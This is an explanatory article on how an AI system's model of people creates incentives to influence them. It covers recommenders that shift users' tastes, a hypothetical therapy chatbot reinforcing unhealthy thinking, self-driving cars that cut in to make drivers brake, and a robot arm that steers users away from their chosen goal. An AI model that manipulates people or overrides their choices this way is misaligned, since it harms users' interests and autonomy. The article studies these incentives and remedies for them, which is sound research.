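# How an AI's Model of People Determines Its Incentive to Influence Them

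## What a model of people is, and when it gives an AI a reason to influence them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from people or acts around them relies on assumptions about how people see, choose, react and change. These assumptions make up the system's human model. For example, its designers may assume that a driver will keep their speed whatever the car beside them does, that a viewer who clicks on a video likes it, or that a person who rates an answer has seen everything relevant to it. Some human models are explicit equations. Others are implied by the training method, and nobody on the team may ever have stated them.

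An AI's model of people affects how accurately it predicts them, and also partly determines whether it gains by influencing them. Influence here means a change, good or bad, in a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour that would not have happened had the AI done nothing. Researchers in robotics, recommender systems and language models have all asked which assumptions about people give an AI a reason to influence them, and what drawbacks replacing those assumptions has.

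Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The rule that gives each outcome a number is called the reward function. The policy is the rule that says what to do in each situation, such as "heater on below 70, otherwise off". It starts out close to random and changes over many rounds to bring in more reward. The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which a system adds up reward. A myopic system counts only the next step, while a system with a horizon of ten will accept a bad step now if the other nine make up for it.

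The person in a room, unlike the room itself, has an opinion about how warm it should be, and the person who reacts to a system is often also the source of its reward. A thermostat scored on its occupant's complaints could therefore do well either by warming the room or by getting the occupant used to the cold.

### Four places for a human model

Engineers give a system a model of people most explicitly when they program a prediction of what people will do. A delivery robot on a pavement, for example, needs to predict how nearby pedestrians will move, and that prediction may or may not include their reactions to the robot. If it assumes that everyone will keep walking whatever the robot does, no plan can score better by getting someone to step aside. Once the prediction includes reactions, edging forward to make people step aside may become the best plan for the same robot with the same goal.

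Inferring what people want from their choices also requires a human model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a robot can interpret many kinds of behaviour as a choice among options, including picking one of two trajectories, demonstrating a task, pushing the robot aside, and even switching it off. A person who presses the off button could have let the robot continue, so the robot can infer that they prefer what it had done so far, followed by stillness, to what it was about to do. In many of these cases nobody observes the list of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong list can lead to a wrong conclusion. If a person never noticed a shorter route, a robot that assumes they knew of it will conclude that they dislike it.

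Somebody must also decide whose judgement counts as reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, people compare outputs, and engineers fit a reward model (an estimated reward function) to their choices and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward is therefore based on the raters' judgement at the moment they rate. Even when only one person's judgement counts, somebody must decide which of their judgements to use, since the person may judge things differently before and after an AI influences them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot whose designers learn a reward model from a user, Charlie, at one moment, and then train the chatbot in simulated conversations to satisfy it. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns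 of thought at that moment, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have come to doubt them.

Charlie's chatbot practises on simulated conversations, but the people any system meets in training, real or simulated, act as its human model. If they never react in a certain way, the system gets no practice in provoking that reaction. Standard RLHF makes a strong assumption of this sort, that a person sends one message and never replies. As Lambert describes it, engineers draw each prompt from a dataset, the model writes one answer, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Such training cannot reward an answer for its effect on the user's next message, though it can still favour answers that sway the raters.

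Researchers often use the same equations in several of these places. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that a model that predicts behaviour from a known reward can also be used to infer the reward from behaviour. If the model cannot explain what people do even when researchers know their reward, it will not recover the right reward from their behaviour either.

### The Boltzmann rule

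The usual equation is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but with errors. In the form that Jeon and colleagues give, simplified to options with certain outcomes, the probability that a person picks option $c$ from a set $C$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward the person attaches to the option and $\beta$ says how rarely they err. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, the rule runs from completely random choice at $\beta = 0$ to perfect choice as $\beta$ grows without limit. Take a viewer for whom one film is worth 3 and another is worth 2. At $\beta = 1$ the viewer picks the better film 73% of the time ($e^3$ divided by $e^3 + e^2$). At $\beta = 4$ the figure is 98%.

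A designer can also use the rule in reverse to infer what people want from the choices they make, but the result depends heavily on the assumed $\beta$. Suppose viewers pick the first film 73% of the time. A designer who assumes $\beta = 1$ concludes that it is better by one point, while one who assumes $\beta = 4$ concludes that it is better by only a quarter of a point. The standard reward model in RLHF is this rule with two options and $\beta$ set to 1, so the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores.

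Besides being convenient, the rule has a theoretical justification. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the description that assumes the least about someone who, on average, settles for an option within a given margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$. Other accounts of noisy choice are also plausible. In random-utility models, which marketing researchers use widely, people always choose the option they value most, but their values vary randomly. Carroll and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality "clearly wrong" as a model of human feedback.

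A gap that matters more for influence is that the formula treats the reward $r$ as fixed. Unless designers add something to the rule, a system that applies it will treat a choice that its own behavior caused as ordinary evidence of what the person wanted all along.

### Models of people that nobody wrote

Designers do not have the last word on any of this, because a trained system can form a model of people that no one put there. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a general result of this kind. They consider an agent that can reach a wide range of goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, with a chance of success that falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction $\delta$. Give such an agent either-or goals, watch which branch it goes for, and its choices reveal how likely the environment is to respond in each way to each action.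 For a response of probability $P$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n = 51$, $\delta = 0.1$ and an even-odds response, that is about 0.11, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The policy contains the information whether or not the designers built a model.

If people are part of the environment, the policy should encode their responses too. This is an extrapolation, because the theorem concerns finite, fully observed environments and does not single out people. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) loosens the conditions and also covers less general agents. The policy may still encode rare responses inaccurately, since the bound allows large relative errors when $P$ is small. Richens and colleagues also show that the policy of a myopic agent, one that is optimal only for immediate outcomes, need not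 reveal anything about how the environment responds.

Language models offer more direct evidence, though some of it is weaker than it first looked. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a language model's user model as the inferences it makes about the user during their interaction. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to recover users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama 2 chat model, with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the users' wording, with no language model involved, does almost as well. The probes may therefore have detected only the users' wording, rather than inferences the model had made about them.

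Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoided this problem by intervening. They compressed a model's internal state after a conversation into 128 numbers, trained so that a second copy of the model, which never saw the conversation, would give the same answers about the user when it received them. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing these numbers flipped 78% of answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for steering the raw internal state and 13% for a random edit. The edits also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes. Changing the model's estimate of the user's intent also changed whether it refused a harmful request. The request itself was held fixed, so the user's wording cannot explain the change. The models tested were small, and guessing someone's gender or intent is very different from predicting how they will respond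 to flattery, but such a guess is still a model of a person, and it affects what the system does.

### When influence pays

Defining an AI's influence on someone requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. They define a person's cognitive state as anything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it produces a different distribution over sequences of cognitive states than the inaction policy does. The condition is $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$, where $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy.

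An AI has an incentive to influence a person when every policy that is best by its objective influences them. If even one of the best policies leaves the person as they would have been if the AI had done nothing, there is no incentive by this definition, although training might still produce one that does influence them. Doing nothing is easy to define for a chatbot that can stay silent, but harder for a video site whose home page has to show something. Carroll and colleagues concede this practical difficulty and defend the do-nothing baseline as a tool for theory.

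A small example, the author's own, shows how much depends on the human model. A recommender serves one user for 10 steps. Serving the user's present taste earns a reward of 5 per step. The recommender can instead use one step, for a reward of 0, to show content that shifts the taste. It then serves the new taste for the remaining nine steps, each worth 8 by the new taste but 2 by the old. If the recommender does nothing, the taste stays the same.

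| Human model | Serve the present taste | Try to shift it | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes cannot change | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 5 = 45 | Serve |
| Tastes can change; the current taste counts | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 8 = 72 | Shift |
| Tastes can change; the original taste counts | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 | Serve |

The available actions are the same in every row. An influence incentive appears only where two assumptions meet: tastes can move, and the moved taste does the scoring. (It also takes a long enough horizon, since over two steps shifting would earn 8 against 10.)

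Assuming that tastes cannot change protects the user only if the recommender plans with that assumption. A recommender that learns by trial and error from real clicks does not. If tastes can change, the trials that change them score 72, and training reinforces what the recommender did in those trials, regardless of what its designers believed about tastes.

### Paths and side effects

An older and narrower definition concerns how influence reaches the objective. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what, with the AI's decision and its objective marked on them. An AI has what they call an instrumental control incentive on a variable if a hypothetical choice of its effect on that variable, made separately from all its other effects, would change its expected score. They prove that a diagram allows such an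 incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes this as what the agent "wants" to influence, though the definition concerns what raises the score and requires no desire.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a recommender. Posts affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, the recommender's objective, so there is a path from posts to the objective through the user's opinions. They propose breaking this path by rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts. Posts may still change the user's opinions, but changing them no longer increases the reward. This is another form of the last row of the table, and it works only if the predictor captures what the original user would click on. If engineers fit the predictor to clicks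 that earlier posts had already shaped, that influence affects the reward again through the predictor.

The definitions differ on side effects. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI whose objective rewards only the randomness of its own behaviour. No path leads from anyone's preferences to that objective, so the diagram shows no incentive. But if random behaviour happens to change people, every best policy changes them, and the comparison with inaction counts that as an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues chose this broader definition because they doubt that side effects are reliably harmless.

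The diagram is useful because a designer can draw it without knowing any of the quantities, but this also means it cannot distinguish strong incentives from weak ones. If the new taste in the example earned 5.5 a step instead of 8, shifting the user's taste would earn 49.5 in total and leaving it alone would earn 50. The best policy would then leave it alone, but the diagram would still show the path through the user's taste.

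### Influence and manipulation

These definitions don't settle whether the influence is bad. A mathematics tutor is useful only if it changes its pupils, and Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, calls an influence incentive over someone's actions a manipulation incentive if the influence leaves that person worse off and a cooperation incentive if it leaves them better off.

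In the taste example, this test gives two answers. The user gains 22 points from the shift by the new taste and loses 32 by the old one. So whether the shift is manipulation depends on the earlier decision about whose judgement counts, and that decision can't be made from the scores. Every number in the table would be the same whether the new taste was for chamber music or online betting. Many people would also want to know how the recommender caused the change, which Ward's test leaves out.

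Manipulation also makes people's choices less reliable evidence of what they want. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make people behave in any way, and is indifferent to who does what, then an observer can learn nothing about people's preferences from their behaviour.

Ward tries to remove an AI's incentive to manipulate people by changing its model of them. In Ward's example, two people each have an AI assistant that must learn, by observing people's actions, which of two vaccines its owner prefers. One assistant can poison the other person, who then gives no feedback, and this changes what the other assistant learns. Ward proposes that the assistants assume all people want similar things. The other person's choices then carry information about the assistant's own owner, which the assistant would lose by poisoning that person. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the benefit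 looks temporary, because once the assistant has learned all it can, the other person's choices are no longer useful to it and the reason to manipulate returns. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward agreed that the worry was fair and was unsure about endorsing the proposal, but still thought an assumption about the training environment was the right type of solution.

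## A self-driving car that expects other drivers to react

Ward's assistants had to work out what people want. A self-driving car has a more basic need, which is to predict what the drivers around it will do. Suppose it has to move into the next lane, where a person is driving slightly behind it. The car's planner, the software that picks steering and acceleration, compares possible manoeuvres by their reward, which typically covers progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. What a manoeuvre earns also depends on the other driver. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, write the problem in a form that covers most work in the area:

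$$a_R^* = \arg\max_{a_R} R_R\big(s, a_R, g(s, a_R)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current traffic situation, $a_R$ is a sequence of actions by the car (R for robot), and $R_R$ is the car's total reward over its horizon. The human model $g$ takes the situation and the car's plan and returns the driver's predicted actions. Many planners carry out only the first step of the best plan, then replan from the new traffic situation.

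Nothing in the formula asks the car to influence anyone. To see where influence comes from, consider a small change to the plan. By the chain rule, its effect on the reward is

$$\frac{dR_R}{da_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial a_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial a_H}\cdot\frac{dg}{da_R}$$

where $a_H$ stands for the driver's actions. The first term is the direct effect of the car's own movement. The second is the effect that runs through the driver: how much the driver's actions matter to the car's reward, times how much those actions change with the car's plan. In traffic the driver's actions nearly always matter, since a driver who brakes opens a gap. Whether they change with the plan is up to the human model. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, single out this derivative as the part that captures the car's influence.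 If the model sets it to zero, the car has nothing to gain through the driver. If the model does not, maximising the reward means exploiting the driver's reactions along with everything else.

### Predicting first and planning afterwards

The simplest model of a human driver assumes that they will keep their current speed and heading. Sripathy and colleagues also use a more elaborate model, in which the driver pursues their own goals as well as possible but ignores the car. This model can predict, for example, that a driver is about to turn into a bottleneck. But its prediction is the same whatever the car plans, so it gives the car no more incentive to influence the driver than the simplest model does.

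Suppose the car scores 10 for merging ahead if the driver brakes, and −100 if the driver keeps going and the cars collide. Waiting and merging behind scores 4. A planner that predicts the driver will keep a constant speed compares −100 with 4, and waits.

Cars that treat people as moving obstacles are too cautious. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes how such cars never get to merge onto a highway, or get stuck at four-way stops.

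### A driver who makes the best of the car's move

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, replaced the fixed prediction with a driver who responds:

$$g(s, a_R) = \arg\max_{a_H} R_H(s, a_R, a_H)$$

The driver takes the car's plan as given and chooses the best response according to their own reward function $R_H$. Sadigh and colleagues estimated that function through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain people's behaviour. This is a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game with the car as leader. It deliberately simplifies the full game, in which the driver also tries to influence the car. Dragan explains that the full game is computationally intractable, has many equilibria when the two sides want different things, and describes everyday decisions badly.

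Suppose the driver in the made-up example has a penalty of 2 for braking and 100 for a collision. Their best response to a merge is to brake, so the planner now compares 10 with 4 and merges ahead. The car's best plan works by making someone brake. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows this reversal in their own system, where the car merges behind a driver it models as an obstacle and ahead of one it models as responding.

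Their car also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. The optimiser produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. But designers can specify the effect they want. Dragan describes the intersection case as one where the car's reward was higher if the person went first, and the longer version of the work, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), presents targeting particular effects on drivers as a feature. In such cases the designers chose the effect and the optimiser found a way to produce it. Merging is the clearer example of influence that nobody requested, because a reward for the car's own progress is enough to produce it.

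In a driving-simulator study that Dragan summarises, the car earned significantly more reward when it planned with the best-response model than when it treated people as obstacles. The reward measures the car's performance, so this result doesn't show how the drivers fared.

The same kind of planning can also help the person. Dragan describes a robot that hands people objects and is rewarded for their physical comfort. People tend to take a mug in whatever way is easiest at the time, even if they then have to twist their arm to put it down. The robot predicts this and holds the mug so that the easiest grip is also a good one for putting it down. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, used Sadigh and colleagues' planner to make drivers open up space, so that autonomous cars could bunch together and more vehicles would fit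 on the road. They proved that the best arrangement of vehicles at most doubles a road's capacity compared with the worst assignment of vehicles to lanes. Once the lane assignment is right, reordering vehicles adds at most 20% on a three-lane road. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that optimising the car's reward "can implicitly manipulate" what the human driver does.

A planner that counts on people's reactions must predict them accurately. With the numbers above, merging ahead is better than waiting only if the driver is more than about 95% likely to brake. A driver who is looking at a phone may not brake at all. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) shows a car that abandons the merge when it senses that the driver is distracted. In this case, better information about the driver keeps the car from trying to influence them.

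A more accurate estimate of what a driver wants can also lead the car to influence them. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a driver who prefers to go 25 metres per second but is following an autonomous car going 20. If the car only observes the driver, it estimates their preferred speed at about 19.9, because the driver is stuck behind it. If it varies its own behaviour to provoke reactions, it estimates 23.6. Wang and colleagues suggest a cutoff of 23, above which the car brakes in front of the driver to push them into the faster lane, so the car would brake for this driver only with the more accurate estimate.

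Modelling reactions also takes more computing time. Sripathy and colleagues therefore let a simulated car switch between models of human drivers, using the slower one only when the expected gain justifies the extra computation. It performed about as well as a car that always used the best model. Although they don't discuss this, switching also means the car has an incentive to influence other drivers only during parts of a drive, likely including tight situations where pushing other drivers would help it.

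### Drivers who learn

The best-response driver reacts to the same move in the same way every time. Sagheb and colleagues tested whether real people do. They rewarded a simulated car for slowing the human driver down and gave it a penalty of 10 for a collision. Because the car was explicitly rewarded for influence, the study shows how long influence lasts but not whether it would have arisen without that reward. The planner assumed that drivers wanted to go fast and had a collision penalty of 100, ten times the car's, so it rated cutting in front of them as a good move.

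Forty-five people took part online and ten in person. Each met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. The in-person participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They had first practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so a general improvement in driving is unlikely to explain their results.

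At first people tended to yield. On the highway and at the intersection, online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first. At the roundabout they rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. In all three settings, the in-person drivers got significantly further along the road by the end, having learned to anticipate and avoid the car. These results come from a simulator, where a driver who misjudges a pass only loses points, so people on a real road might take longer to start challenging the car.

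Sagheb and colleagues then gave the car a human model that includes this learning:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$

$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The driver's current strategy $z$, such as aggressive or defensive, determines what they do. (For other robots, $z$ represents how willing a person is to adapt.) The rules $\phi$ determine how the strategy changes in response to the car. Earlier models hold $\phi$ fixed, while the last equation lets the car's behaviour change the rules, as when a driver who has given way many times starts speeding up to close the gap. The car can't observe $z$ or $\phi$, so it keeps a probability distribution over both and updates it from what the driver does. It picks actions for their reward over the whole series of encounters. The car therefore has a reason not to cut in now if doing so would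 make the driver harder to slow down later.

Twenty people drove in a simulator alongside this adaptive car and two others. One used the fixed best-response model, and the other used the same model with random noise added to the car's actions. Each person met each car 60 times. The adaptive car held drivers back significantly more than either of the others, both on the highway and at the intersection, and it was still crossing the intersection first at the end. The noisy car held drivers back less, so erratic driving does not explain the result. But participants rated the adaptive car as harder to predict and reported changing their own driving more because of it.

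Sagheb and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the adaptive planner on a drone, with extra reward for keeping people unsure of what the drone was optimising. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. Over 25 meetings, it spent significantly less time backing away from people than a drone with the fixed model. The fixed-model drone backed away somewhat more in later meetings than in early ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that people learned to make it yield is weaker than for the car.

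The fixed model's mistake had given drivers some protection, since after a few encounters they could get past a car that kept predicting that they would yield. Correcting the mistake removed that protection. But a more accurate model can also lead the car to push less. Sagheb and colleagues describe the adaptive car holding back from a merge because it predicts that the driver would swerve around it. At the intersection, it also had fewer collisions than either of the other cars. Going back to a cruder human model would therefore make the car slower and somewhat less safe.

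### Charging the car for the inconvenience it causes

The other option is to keep the accurate model and change what the car optimises. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that a selfish objective had done little harm while cars merely predicted people and kept out of their way. With planners that model reactions, the same objective produced cars that cut people off. They kept the best-response driver and added a charge to the car's cost (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed):

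$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

$C_H$ is the driver's cost under the car's plan, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the driver's cost in some alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much the difference matters. In the made-up example, braking raises the driver's cost by 2, so merging ahead is now worth $10 - 2\lambda_c$ to the car, and it waits once $\lambda_c$ is above 3. The car still correctly predicts that the driver would brake. Subtracting $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ means that the car isn't penalized for costs it didn't cause, and taking the maximum means that it isn't rewarded for leaving the driver better off.

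The penalty for inconveniencing another driver depends on a baseline, as the definition of influence does. Sun and colleagues try three baselines, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help the driver, or carries on as before. They simulate a driver who wants to turn right while the car approaches from the left. If the baseline is a car that carries on, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car incurs no penalty and goes first. Under either of the other two baselines, it lets the driver go first.

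In other simulations, raising $\lambda_c$ made the car leave a larger gap when merging, or wait to turn left until the driver had passed. But a higher $\lambda_c$ did not always reduce influence. In one scenario, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, a driver was approaching in the opposite lane, and another vehicle was following the car. With a high enough $\lambda_c$, the car backed up to block the vehicle behind it until the approaching driver had passed. The penalty covered only influence on the approaching driver, so the car was not penalized for holding up the vehicle behind it.

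Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive this way. They fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian interstate and tested them on 53 others. The cost function with the courtesy term produced paths significantly closer to the real ones. Fitting to human data could be a way to set $\lambda_c$, but they doubt that a car should necessarily imitate human drivers, and they consider the weight hard to choose.

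The remedy also depends on measuring the right effects on other drivers. Sun and colleagues count factors such as speed, comfort and safety distance. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes judging cars by their effects on the people around them, and its merging study also measured how safe drivers felt and how hard they had to work. Slow changes in people are even harder to include. The courteous car in the simulations planned only one second ahead, so its penalty could account for a driver's sudden braking but not a habit of aggressive driving picked up over months of meeting such cars.

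## A robot arm that estimates how willing its user is to change goals

The best-response driver reacts to the car but keeps the same reward function. A robot built to help someone may have more to influence, because the person's goal can change while they work together. Researchers have studied this with robot arms under shared autonomy, where a person steers with a joystick and the robot adds its own movements. Such arms could give people with limited use of their hands more independence, but the arm has many joints and a joystick controls only a few directions at once, so the robot has to work out what the person is reaching for. Its model of the person determines whether it also gains by changing that goal.

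### A user whose goal stays the same

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, assume that the user has one goal from a known list, such as grasping the canteen, the block or the glass on a table, and keeps it until the task ends. The user pushes the joystick in roughly the best direction for that goal and takes no account of the robot's help. After each push, the robot updates the probability of every goal by Bayes' rule. It then looks for the movement $a$ with the lowest expected cost:

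$$Q(b, a, u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, a, u)$$

$b(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, $x$ is the arm's position and $u$ is the user's input. If $g$ is the goal, $Q_g$ is the cost of making the movement and then finishing the task as well as possible. When all three objects lie ahead, moving forward helps with each, so the robot can start helping before it has identified which one the user wants.

In this model no movement of the arm can change the user's goal, so the robot gains nothing by trying. The robot also updates its probabilities only from the joystick, not from the arm's path. Otherwise it could move towards the glass, observe the arm approaching it, and become more confident that the user wants the glass. The formula assumes that the robot will know the goal for certain one step later, so the robot never acts just to make the user reveal it.

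Ten people compared the system with a simpler one that helped only with the most likely goal. With the new system, they grasped objects faster and used the joystick less, but they leaned towards the simpler one. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the simpler system) to 7 (the new one), though the difference from neutral was not statistically significant. One user, who agreed that the new system was faster, said "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Some users who liked the new system let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its course. The robot thus changed how people steered, even though its model excluded this possibility and gave it no reason to do so. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to people and robots working as a team, where it also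 cut idle time and collisions.

### A user who may switch

Users are not always right about their goals. They may choose a grip that will slip, or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, therefore built a robot that has its own ranking of the goals and estimates how willing the user is to change. If the user has goal $m_h$ and believes the robot is heading for $m_r$, the user's next goal $m_h'$ follows

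$$P(m_h' \mid \alpha, m_h, m_r) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } m_h' = m_r \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if } m_h' = m_h \end{cases}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the user's adaptability. At 0 the user never switches goals, and at 1 the user switches as soon as the robot's goal is clear. The user can judge that goal only from the arm's movements. Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that people remember only the last few movements, and they call this the bounded-memory adaptation model. In their experiment a memory of one step was enough, because most people who changed their minds did so in response to the robot's latest move.

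The robot can't observe the user's goal or $\alpha$, so it keeps a joint probability distribution over both. It needs to estimate them together because if the arm moves right and the user then pushes right, the user may have switched goals or may have wanted the right-hand bottle all along.

Suppose the robot already knows that the user wants the left bottle and considers five values of $\alpha$ equally likely: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The robot moves clearly to the right, and the user keeps pushing left. The probability of this response under the five values is 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, respectively, so the values now have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%. After one refusal, the robot's average estimate of $\alpha$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

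### Why the robot needs a penalty for disagreeing

When a robot and its partner carry a table and pull in opposite directions, the table doesn't move, so a robot rewarded only for finishing must give way to a stubborn partner. Under shared autonomy, by contrast, only the robot moves the arm, and the joystick just sends it information. If the robot gets a reward of 11 for the right bottle and 10 for the left, whichever one the user wants, its best plan is to ignore the joystick and always take the right bottle.

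Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract 0.32 for each step on which the robot appears to pursue a different goal from the user's. A rough calculation shows the effect. If the user switches with probability $\alpha$ at each step, the disagreement lasts $1/\alpha$ steps on average, so insisting on the right bottle pays when

$$\frac{0.32}{\alpha} < 11 - 10, \quad\text{that is, when } \alpha > 0.32$$

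With $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot expects two steps of disagreement, for a penalty of 0.64, so it insists. It complies when $\alpha = 0.25$, because it then expects four steps and a penalty of 1.28.

This calculation ignores that the robot doesn't know $\alpha$ and may spend a step or two finding out, that it discounts later rewards, and that the two bottles may not be equally far away. Most importantly, it ignores that the task ends when the arm reaches a bottle, which caps the penalty. Three steps of disagreement add up to a penalty of 0.96, so a robot three steps from its preferred bottle will keep going even if the user never gives in. Similarly, in simulation, users with $\alpha = 0$ sometimes ended up at the robot's goal because the arm was nearly there by the time the robot had worked out that they were stubborn.

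The penalty protects stubborn users, but it also gives the robot a reason to change the minds of the others. Without the penalty, the user's goal doesn't affect the robot's score, so the robot gains nothing by changing it, though a user who watches the arm may switch anyway. Once the penalty is added, the robot can stop losing points either by complying or by getting the user to agree. As in the recommender example, the user's goal can change, and the robot is then scored against the new goal. If designers based the penalty on the user's first goal, winning the user over would not stop the penalty, and the robot would insist on its own bottle only when within three steps of it. However, it would also stop steering users who would be glad of the correction.

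### What 51 people did

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot on 51 people, each of whom cleared two bottles off a table three times. Participants said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the experimenters then made the other bottle the better goal for the robot. Each person worked with one of three versions of the robot, which differed only in a few settings of the same model.

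| Robot | Setting | Where the arm went | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistance | $\alpha$ fixed at 0, equal rewards for both bottles | 15 of 17 people kept their own goal in all three trials | Highest, but not significantly above mutual adaptation |
| Mutual adaptation | $\alpha$ estimated from the joystick | 9 of 16 people ended at the robot's goal in the last trial | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Fixed goal | $\alpha$ fixed at 1, or no penalty | Always the robot's goal | Significantly below mutual adaptation |

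Setting $\alpha$ to 1 makes the robot ignore the user because it always expects the disagreement to end after one more step, with a penalty of 0.32. Further resistance cannot change this expectation, since the setting assumes that no user is stubborn. With $\alpha$ set to 0, the robot expects never to change the user's mind, but it would still take its own bottle whenever it was close enough unless the two rewards were also equal.

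Under mutual adaptation, 12 of the 16 people went along with the robot in at least one trial, and only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. Only two of the 17 people given plain assistance changed goals. The robot's behaviour therefore very likely caused the switches under mutual adaptation.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Trust did not differ significantly between plain assistance and mutual adaptation, but groups of about 17 people are too small to rule out a difference. The experimenters told people in these two groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They describe no such warning for the fixed robot, which may explain part of that robot's lower trust score.

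### When the robot's goal is the wrong one

The two bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the robot's choice was better only because the experimenters had assigned it a higher reward. More than half the participants still followed the robot, and their trust in it stayed high, so people's willingness to follow such a robot is poor evidence that its choice is right.

The model cannot represent the possibility that the robot is wrong about the goals. When a user resists, the robot treats the user as stubborn and lowers its estimate of $\alpha$, but it does not revise its assumption that its own bottle is the better one. It therefore cannot distinguish a user who insists on the left bottle because the right one is cracked from a user who dislikes being corrected.

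Designers could allow for error. Suppose the robot's goal is better by 1 with probability $q$ and worse by 1 otherwise. The expected gain from insisting falls from 1 to $2q - 1$, and the threshold rises to

$$\alpha > \frac{0.32}{2q-1}$$

A robot that is 80% sure should insist only if $\alpha$ is above 0.53. If it is less than 66% sure, it should comply with every user. Even this version learns nothing about the bottles from the user's resistance, though that resistance may be the best evidence available.

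By Ward's test, the same arm movement is help if the right-hand bottle is better for the user and manipulation if it is worse. But the robot gives no reason for its choice and just moves the arm until the user gives up. That seems hard to defend as a way of changing someone's mind, even when the robot has chosen the better bottle, at least if it could have explained its choice.

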